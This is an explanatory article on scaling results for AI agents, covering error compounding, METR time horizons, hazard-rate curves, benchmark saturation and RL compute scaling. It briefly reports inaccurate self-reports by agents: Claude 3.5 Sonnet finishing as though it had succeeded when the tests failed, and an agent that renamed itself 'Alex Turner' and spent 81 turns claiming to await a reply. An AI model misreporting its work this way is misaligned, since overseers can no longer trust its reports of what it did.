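# Scaling results for AI agents and what they suggest about the pace of progress

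## Agents, scaling laws and the question about 2025

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. It can open files, run programs and browse websites, and may keep going for minutes or hours, whereas a chatbot answers a question in one go. Researchers have known since about 2020 that language models improve in regular ways as developers use more computation on them, and have since looked for similar patterns in agents. Forecasters use these patterns to predict how soon agents will do work that companies now pay people to do.

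### One task, step by step

Anthropic published the log of a typical agent task, in which its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model fixed a bug in an open-source project in twelve steps. The model received a description of the bug and instructions for reproducing it. It first looked through the project's files with a file-editing tool. Then it wrote a short script to trigger the bug and ran the script with a second tool, which executes commands. After the error appeared, the model edited the source code, ran the script again to check the result, and submitted its fix, which passed the project's tests. Other tasks in the same set took more than a hundred turns.

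The machinery behind this is simple. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes it for the company's coding agent: Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that a program sends the model a prompt, and the model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it is a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model. The model's memory of the task is this growing transcript. The transcript has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens (word fragments) that the model can process at once, so the program condenses it when it grows too long. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same loop in symbols:

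$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history at step $t$, $\pi$ is the model's choice of action $a_t$, $E$ is the environment that returns an observation $o_t$, and $f$ adds the new action and observation to the history.

Not every task needs such a loop. Kim and colleagues, adapting a checklist by Zhu and colleagues, call a task agentic if it requires interacting repeatedly with an environment, gathering information that is incomplete at the start, and adjusting the strategy to feedback. The bug fix meets all three conditions. The model worked on the code repeatedly, did not know at first where the fault was, and used the result of each run to choose its next edit. A self-contained programming exercise meets none of them, because the model can read the whole problem and write the answer at once. This is one reason to be careful with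 older results, since a model can do very well on isolated exercises and still struggle in a real codebase.

The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. An agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and the scaffold. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a deliberately simple scaffold and measured a success rate of about 33% on a set of bug fixes. The best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62.2% on the same set. The strongest scaffolds typically allow more computation per task or include prompts written with the benchmark in mind. Researchers call the effort that goes into prompts, tools and budgets elicitation, and anyone who plots agent scores over time has to ask how much of the rise comes from better elicitation rather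 than better models.

### Power laws and S-curves

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to a resource such as compute, data or number of agents. The best-known ones describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its prediction error, or loss, is low when the model assigns a high probability to the token that actually comes next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

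$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

In this power law, $C$ is the compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, $A$ is a constant, and the exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the loss falls. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a version without a floor and found an exponent of about 0.050 for well-allocated compute. At that rate, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from the trend at the top of their range, though they pointed out that the curve must flatten at some point.

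A success rate behaves differently, since no agent can solve more than 100% of its tasks. For reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards attempts that earn a higher reward, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fit an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

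The success rate starts near $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $A$ (not the constant $A$ of the power law). It is halfway between them when compute reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply it climbs. The table compares Kaplan and colleagues' power law with an S-curve with made-up values: a start of 10%, a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint at 100 units of compute and a steepness of 1.

| Compute | Loss under the power law (1 = start) | Success rate under the S-curve |
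|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 14.5% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 55.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 59.5% |

Suppose a forecaster has measurements only at 10, 100 and 1,000 units. Each tenfold increase has added about 20 percentage points, so the results lie on a perfectly straight line that reaches 76% at 10,000 units, but the S-curve reaches only 59.5%. Real data pose the same problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale and finds that both fit the observed range almost perfectly, because the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most budgets. Extrapolations up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning, which are closer to what agents do.

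### What developers can scale

Pretraining compute, the subject of Kaplan and colleagues' laws, is only one of the resources that go into an agent. Another is compute for RL, which suits agents well where a program can check the result, for instance by running tests (a verifiable reward). RL compute has also grown very fast, by more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, according to Khatri and colleagues. They also note that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, took only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. From that level, RL compute can grow about 27-fold before it equals pretraining compute. Such growth can produce a burst of progress, but it cannot continue at the same pace once RL is a large share of total training compute.

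Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to do a task, often counted in tokens. A developer can raise it by letting the model reason for longer, take more steps or make several attempts. Anthropic reported that many successful bug fixes took more than 100,000 tokens. A developer can also run several agents that split up the work or check one another. In the 260 configurations that Kim and colleagues tested, this improved results on some tasks and made them much worse on others.

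Many agent forecasts use none of these quantities and instead plot performance against model release dates. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, which measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Pimpale and colleagues treat release date as a single stand-in for better algorithms and more training compute, which is convenient because companies rarely publish how much compute they used.

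### Why lower loss does not settle what an agent can do

A predictable fall in pretraining loss does not imply a predictable rise in agents' abilities, because loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them have little to do with whether a bug gets fixed. Loss is only loosely related even to scores on multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of this problem to the wrong answers. A model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the correct option compared with a few specific incorrect ones, and the probabilities of those incorrect options fluctuate with scale in ways that the overall loss does not reflect.

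Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Changing only the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better. These were established language tests, not agent tasks, so the 39% figure can't be assumed to apply to agents.

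The case for loss is stronger than this suggests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews the mixed record, also describes work in which models with the same loss had the same capabilities, whatever their size or architecture, as long as the pretraining data stayed fixed. So loss may be a good way to rank models, but a forecaster also needs the level of loss at which an agent starts to complete a given kind of task, and that is often hard to know in advance.

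Pretraining loss predicts the performance of agents even less well. RL changes a model's behavior after pretraining, and tools and inference budgets change what it can achieve without any further training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with one scaffold and 62.2% with a better one. A scaffold doesn't change a model's pretraining loss, so no formula that takes only the loss as input could have predicted both scores.

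### Three benchmarks

Forecasters therefore look at scores on agent tasks directly, and three sets of tasks come up again and again.

- SWE-bench Verified, the source of the bug fixes above, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced, contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one if its code change passes tests that it cannot see.
- RE-Bench measures research engineering in machine learning with open-ended problems on which, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), human experts had eight hours to get the best score they could.
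- OSWorld consists of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications; XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page gives a human success rate of about 72% and a rate of 12% for the best model at launch in 2024.

Two of the three have since become much less useful for measuring the best models. The top score on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard was 97% in September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models because it is saturated, meaning that the best models fail too few of its tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82), and many of the flawed problems had tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that scores 97% fails only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of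 the flawed ones. Greater skill may explain some of this, but OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* copies the official results for a corrected version of the OSWorld test. In August 2026 it listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, well above the human rate on the original version. The research group Epoch AI interprets a near-perfect score as showing only that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on a Linux computer. XLANG Lab's harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

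### The question in January 2025

None of this saturation had happened when 2025 began. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had just improved sharply with OpenAI's o3, announced in December. The first general agent products were also coming, and HR Grapevine's *We could be working alongside virtual employees by the end of 2025* (2025) reported that OpenAI was likely to launch one before the end of January. On January 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the first agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" in 2025 (quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Predicts A Major Shift*, 2025). In the same post, he expressed confidence that OpenAI knew how to build artificial general intelligence (VentureBeat, 2025). Did the scaling results of the time support such expectations for a single year?

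The answer depends on what the forecast is about. Scaling results bear most directly on forecasts of benchmark scores, meaning the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent completes under test conditions.

It may instead concern reliability in use, meaning whether an agent succeeds every time someone gives it a job and whether the user can tell when it has failed. An average score does not show this. OpenAI audited 138 problems, more than a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts each. Anthropic noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could not see the tests, often finished as though it had succeeded when the tests then failed. Reliability may matter more to a company than a few points on a leaderboard, because an employee who has to check every result can lose much of the time the agent saves.

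The forecast may instead be about adoption, meaning how many people and firms use agents, for which work, and with what effect on output. For *xbench*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) built tests with professional recruiters and marketing firms because they thought ordinary benchmarks provided too little information about this. They describe an agent's productive value as the product of the technology's maturity, the value of a single task and the total demand for such tasks, and they note that a benchmark can measure only the maturity. Adoption also depends on price, habits and firms' willingness to give agents access to their systems.

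Altman's sentence was a hedged prediction about adoption, and its two phrases describe very different levels of it. Agents would arguably "join the workforce" if a few firms had one that worked. To "materially change the output of companies", they would have to be reliable enough for firms to reorganise work around them, and a rising score on SWE-bench Verified could not show that they were.

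## Theory: how small errors limit the length of a task

A bug fix in twelve steps gives an agent twelve chances to go wrong, and a task of a hundred turns gives it a hundred. The simplest model of this rests on three assumptions: the agent gets every step right with the same probability $p$, mistakes at different steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent can manage at that rate:

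$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \approx \frac{-\ln s}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon = 1 - p$ is the error rate per step, and the approximation holds when $\varepsilon$ is small. At 99% accuracy per step, half of all runs get through $\ln(0.5)/\ln(0.99)$, or about 69, steps without an error. At 99.9%, the figure is 693. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that task length is inversely proportional to the error rate, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows tasks ten times as long.

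| Accuracy per step | Steps that half of runs survive | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

Sudden breakthroughs are plausible because small gains in per-step accuracy compound over long tasks. On a test of single steps, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point and looks like stagnation. On a 100-step task, it turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can hide progress in what agents are worth. Pessimists had used the same arithmetic before. The paper's assumptions resemble those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide called "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models write one token after another).

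A forecast for 2025 required an estimate of how fast the error rate would fall, which the formula does not provide. Each doubling of task length requires developers to halve the error rate. If errors per step fell as slowly as Kaplan and colleagues' pretraining loss, which halves with about a million times the compute, a tenfold cut would be out of reach. Optimists had to assume that reinforcement learning, reasoning or better tools would reduce errors much faster.

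### A half-life for agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead rates each task by the time a skilled human needs for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each of those human minutes. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

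$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

$\lambda$ is the hazard rate, the rate at which an agent fails given that it has not failed yet. $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, and it works like the half-life of a radioactive element. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

In this model, the 50% horizon also determines the horizon at every other success rate, because $\lambda$ cancels out of the ratios between them. The 80% horizon is $\ln(0.8)/\ln(0.5) \approx 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon is 0.014 times. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have a 99% horizon of less than two minutes. Ord combined these ratios with METR's original estimate that horizons double every seven months, and calculated that the 80% horizon reaches any given length about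 one year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

Measured ratios are somewhat lower than 0.32. METR's first figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted success curves to METR's data, and the slopes of those curves imply ratios of 0.27 for o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5. On METR's larger, later task set, 19 of the 20 models that Zhao analysed have a ratio of 0.25 or less.

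Some of the shortfall in METR's own early figures may be an artefact of a mistake in its fitting procedure, which METR (2026) found had flattened the curves and generally lowered the 80% horizons. Zhao's ratios come from separate fits, so the mistake is unlikely to explain them. More fundamentally, the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because METR fits one curve with two parameters to each model's results. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. No such set exists, so nobody has checked the ratio of 0.014, even though some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%.

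### How long a model can follow a plan

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a task so easy that any failure had to come from its length. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no outside knowledge, and it doesn't have to plan because the words it is given determine each step.

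Nearly all the models tested, from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, more than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, contained a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. Larger models lasted many more turns than small ones, although the small ones had also mostly mastered the single step.

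Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. Either the growing length of the transcript or the mistakes in it might have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and greater size did not prevent this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to pretraining, which trains a model to continue a text in the most likely way, so that a history full of mistakes makes another mistake likely.

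Earlier errors did not make reasoning models less accurate. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reasoning also helped when a model had to process many words in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 could process no more than six words at the required accuracy of 80%. With it, GPT-5 could process 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the constant-error formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini's to 99.81%. This difference of less than 0.2 percentage points makes the feasible task 18 times as long.

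Adding numbers is much simpler than fixing software, and Sinha and colleagues call progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for real work. Their score also counts a run as failed after one mistake, even if the model later corrects it. Self-conditioning doesn't seem limited to arithmetic, though, since they also found it in three more realistic agent benchmarks. The improvement from reasoning is the stronger evidence for the optimists of early 2025, because reasoning models were new at the time and removed one of the ways in which errors compound.

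### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so it would have roughly even odds on each of them if human time determined its chances.

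Chance can't produce this pattern. Ord's model gives GPT-5 a 63% chance on a 90-minute task and a 40% chance on a three-hour one. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task, and if the runs were independent with those odds, all six would agree on only 3% to 7% of tasks. In fact, all six agreed on about two thirds of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same thing across METR's whole data set, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous. About 60% would have been if runs were independent and length alone set the odds. The paper also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI on average.

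The pattern extends beyond METR's software tasks. On *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, agents succeeded in 49.2% of runs on average. If they had been equally likely to succeed on every task, they would have succeeded in all three runs on 12% of tasks and in at least one of the three on 87%. The actual figures were 32.9% and 65.6%.

This is partly good news for users. An agent with a 50% success rate may be reliable on a good share of tasks, whereas the half-life model implies that its success is uncertain on every attempt. But users have to know which tasks those are, and retrying doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails.

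Researchers disagree about how much the spread in difficulty shortens the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled the spread explicitly and estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. Thomas Kwa of METR and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's curve already reflects the spread because METR fits the curve to all the tasks of each length. Barry's own model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

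### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Ord had offered the constant hazard as a starting point that better data might overturn. Support for it outside METR's tasks is loose: *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the same exponential curve for a set of mathematical puzzles and finds real models fairly close to it, although many of the puzzles depend on a single insight. The first serious challenge came from Hamilton (2026), who refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

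$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^k}$$

The scale $\tau$ sets the typical length, and the shape $k$ determines how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is lower and rises if $k$ is higher. Hamilton estimated $k$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because $k$ was below 1 for every model.

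The choice of curve hardly affects the 50% horizon, but it greatly affects the horizons at high reliability. The table shows what three curves imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. The log-logistic curve is the kind METR fits, with the slope set here so that the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | Log-logistic |
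|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 104 seconds | 6 seconds | 73 seconds |

The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve fitted better for seven others. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

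Zhao's deeper objection is that these curves compare different tasks, so they can't show how the hazard changes within a single task. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent would succeed on 45% of two-hour tasks. With a single half-life, that rate would fall to 20% at four hours, but with this mixture it falls only to 36%. The hazard seems to fall as a task goes on, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, and the split in GPT-5's results suggests that such mixtures are real.

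Repeated runs help a little in testing whether the hazard is constant. If it is, four attempts at a task are as likely to all succeed as one attempt at a task that is four times as long and equally hard per minute. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Either the hazard rises during a task, which is the opposite of Hamilton's reading, or longer tasks are harder per minute from the start, or repeated runs tend to fail together for some shared reason.

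Zhao then showed by experiment that length can make the early steps harder. Qwen3-8B, an open model, attempted each of 100 chains of simple arithmetic eight times. It got all 24 steps of a chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 when the same steps began a 48-step chain. A second model showed a larger drop on chains twice as long. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These were two small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. Still, the result undermines the idea that a long task is just a short one with more steps added, and both Ord's and Hamilton's readings depend on that idea.

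### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The assumption that one mistake ruins a task is the least realistic of the three. A coding agent sees error messages and test results, and can try again. If it repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes before they do lasting damage, its effective error rate is $\varepsilon(1-r)$. With 99% accuracy per step and 90% of mistakes repaired, half of all runs would last at least 693 steps instead of 69, the same gain as from making a tenth as many mistakes.

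In METR's data, humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to about 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, though he notes that a mixture of stronger and weaker participants would produce a similar curve.

Agents often miss the chance to correct an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the faulty information. Typically, an agent changed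 its next action but kept the false assumption behind it.

Wang and colleagues illustrate how this happens with another agent's log. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The early errors don't necessarily support a falling hazard, because a mistake can also prolong a run, as it did here, which makes the error appear proportionally earlier. The sample is also biased because it contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents repair their mistakes and succeed. A language model annotated the sample, and there was no human check of its labels beyond a comparison with existing ones.

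One remedy is to split a long task at a point where someone can verify the result. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and posed the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. This requires a trustworthy intermediate result, and it helps only if the plan is sound. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 others, the error came from the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it.

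## Experiments on training compute

An agent's error rate depends largely on how developers trained its model, and in 2025 they were expanding reinforcement learning (RL) faster than any other part of training. Some forecasters expected this expansion to bring a jump in agents' abilities within the year. Their forecast depended on how much performance improves with more RL compute, but the first large public measurements of this appeared only in the autumn of 2025.

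### How automatic checks train a model

Khatri and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems, and each round of their training follows the same steps:

1. The system draws 48 problems from a collection of about 53,000, and the model writes 16 solutions to each. A solution can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of final answer.
2. A program discards the reasoning, compares the final answer with the correct one and assigns a reward of +1 or −1. For programming problems, it runs the code against tests instead.
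3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same problem.
4. It adjusts the model so that every token of an above-average solution becomes a little more likely and every token of a below-average one a little less likely. A limit on each change stops one batch from altering the model too much.
5. The updated model attempts the next batch.

In GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, the comparison in step 3 is

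$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$ and the mean and standard deviation cover all the solutions to that problem. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so each correct solution gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

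Long agent tasks are hard to train on with RL. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will complete only 0.6% of 100-step tasks if any single mistake causes failure. A group of 16 attempts then has a 91% chance of containing no successes. RL can make a model succeed more often at a task, but only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

In reinforcement learning (RL), even a successful attempt gives the model little information, because the reward is a single number for thousands of tokens and doesn't show which of them mattered. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as next-token prediction does.

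### Predicting a long run from a short one

Researchers had found regular scaling in RL before they applied RL to language models. In 2021, Andy Jones trained agents to play the board game Hex and showed that the performance achievable with a fixed amount of compute falls predictably as the board gets larger. In 2023, Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied image-processing networks trained by RL. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding as a power law relating performance to both the size of the network and the amount of interaction with the environment. However, most office work lacks the unlimited practice and exact score that a game offers.

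Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for similar regularity in language models. Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion parameters. They began with short runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours to compare design choices, and combined the best into a recipe they call ScaleRL. Then they undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. They tested the model every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and fitted the S-curve to the results.

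The ceiling of the curve depended on the training recipe. Calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Other choices, such as how to scale the rewards, mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many solutions ran past the length limit.

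Early results could also be misleading about which method was better. Raising the model's output limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours, so the run looked worse for a long time, but it also raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%. Repeated runs suggest an error margin of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling, so the difference is probably real. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, had a ceiling of 71% and overtook the small model using a sixth of the small model's RL compute.

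The headline test was the run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A fit to its first half gave a ceiling $A$ of 64.5%, a midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 10,909 GPU-hours and a steepness $B$ of 1.70. The share of the total gain that the run should have made by a given point is

$$\frac{R(C)-R_0}{A-R_0} = \frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

At 50,000 GPU-hours, $(10{,}909/50{,}000)^{1.70}$ is about 0.075, and 1/1.075 is 93%. The same calculation at other points gives:

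| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 200,000 | 99% |

The second half of the run followed the predicted curve closely, but there was little improvement left to predict. By the fitted curve, doubling the compute from 50,000 GPU-hours adds less than 5% of the total gain, or at most about 3 percentage points, so a forecast of no further improvement would have been almost as accurate. The 16,000-hour runs, which the researchers predicted from the first 8,000 hours, and the run with Llama 4 Scout were also about 90% of the way to the ceiling when the predictions began.

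Still, the estimated ceiling depended on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the same first half puts the ceiling at 100%, or at 74% if the first 5,000 GPU-hours are left out, while the S-curve gives 64.5% in both cases. The method can help a company decide whether to continue a run, but it is much less useful for forecasting a whole industry, because the formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and companies change both with each generation.

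### Larger models and more attempts

Tan and colleagues varied the size of the model. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure $L$ is the share of test problems that a model gets wrong, and they fit

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $E(N)$ sets the starting level, and $k(N)$ determines how fast failures fall as RL compute $C$ grows. If $k$ were 0.1, for example, ten times the compute would leave 79% of the failures. $k$ rises with model size but levels off towards $K_{\max}$. Up to 32 billion parameters, the larger model always performed better with the same compute. Beyond that size the advantage shrank, and the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first because it could train for more steps with the same compute.

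A fit to the models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted the efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model well. Tan and colleagues also found that repeating a small set of good problems worked nearly as well as using a larger set.

Under Tan and colleagues' power law, failures keep falling towards zero, whereas Khatri and colleagues' S-curve levels off at a ceiling. The largest of Tan and colleagues' runs used only about $10^{20}$ operations, so they may have ended before any levelling-off was visible.

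Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of RL compute, and used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find out. They count compute in attempted solutions:

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

Here $B_p$ is the number of problems in each batch, $n$ the number of attempts at each problem and $M$ the number of updates to the model. As the budget grows, the best strategy is to make more attempts at each problem rather than only train for longer. On problems that the model already solved 30% to 60% of the time, extra attempts made it more consistent. On problems that it solved at most about 6% of the time, they helped it find rare correct solutions to learn from.

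But the best number of attempts per problem stops rising at 512, with the researchers having tried up to 2,048. They argue that such a limit is expected when the starting model and the set of problems stay the same. If so, a company that wants continued gains from RL needs better pretrained models or new problems as well as more chips.

### Ord's exchange rate

Ord compared RL compute with inference compute using two graphs that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. The graphs show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain requires twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute requires about 10,000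 times more RL compute.

A later OpenAI graph, which also covers o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. If both RL graphs are straight lines, a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 4,000 times the compute on the earlier graph and 7,000 times on the later one. The figure of 10,000 is therefore rounded, but the general conclusion still holds.

Ord also checked the estimate against finished models. By his rule, ten times the RL compute should improve performance about as much as three times the inference compute. o3 used about ten times o1's RL compute and matched o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 also matched o3 with a third of the tokens, but OpenAI has not published how much RL compute GPT-5 used, so Ord had to infer the tenfold increase from the result. The models may also have differed in other ways, and if some of the gain came from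 a better pretrained model, RL scales even less well than he estimates.

Ord argues that such an inefficient method could produce fast progress because it started from almost no compute, so the early increases added little compute. The table shows how each further tenfold increase changes total training compute if pretraining stays the same.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute grows by |
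|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 times |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 times |

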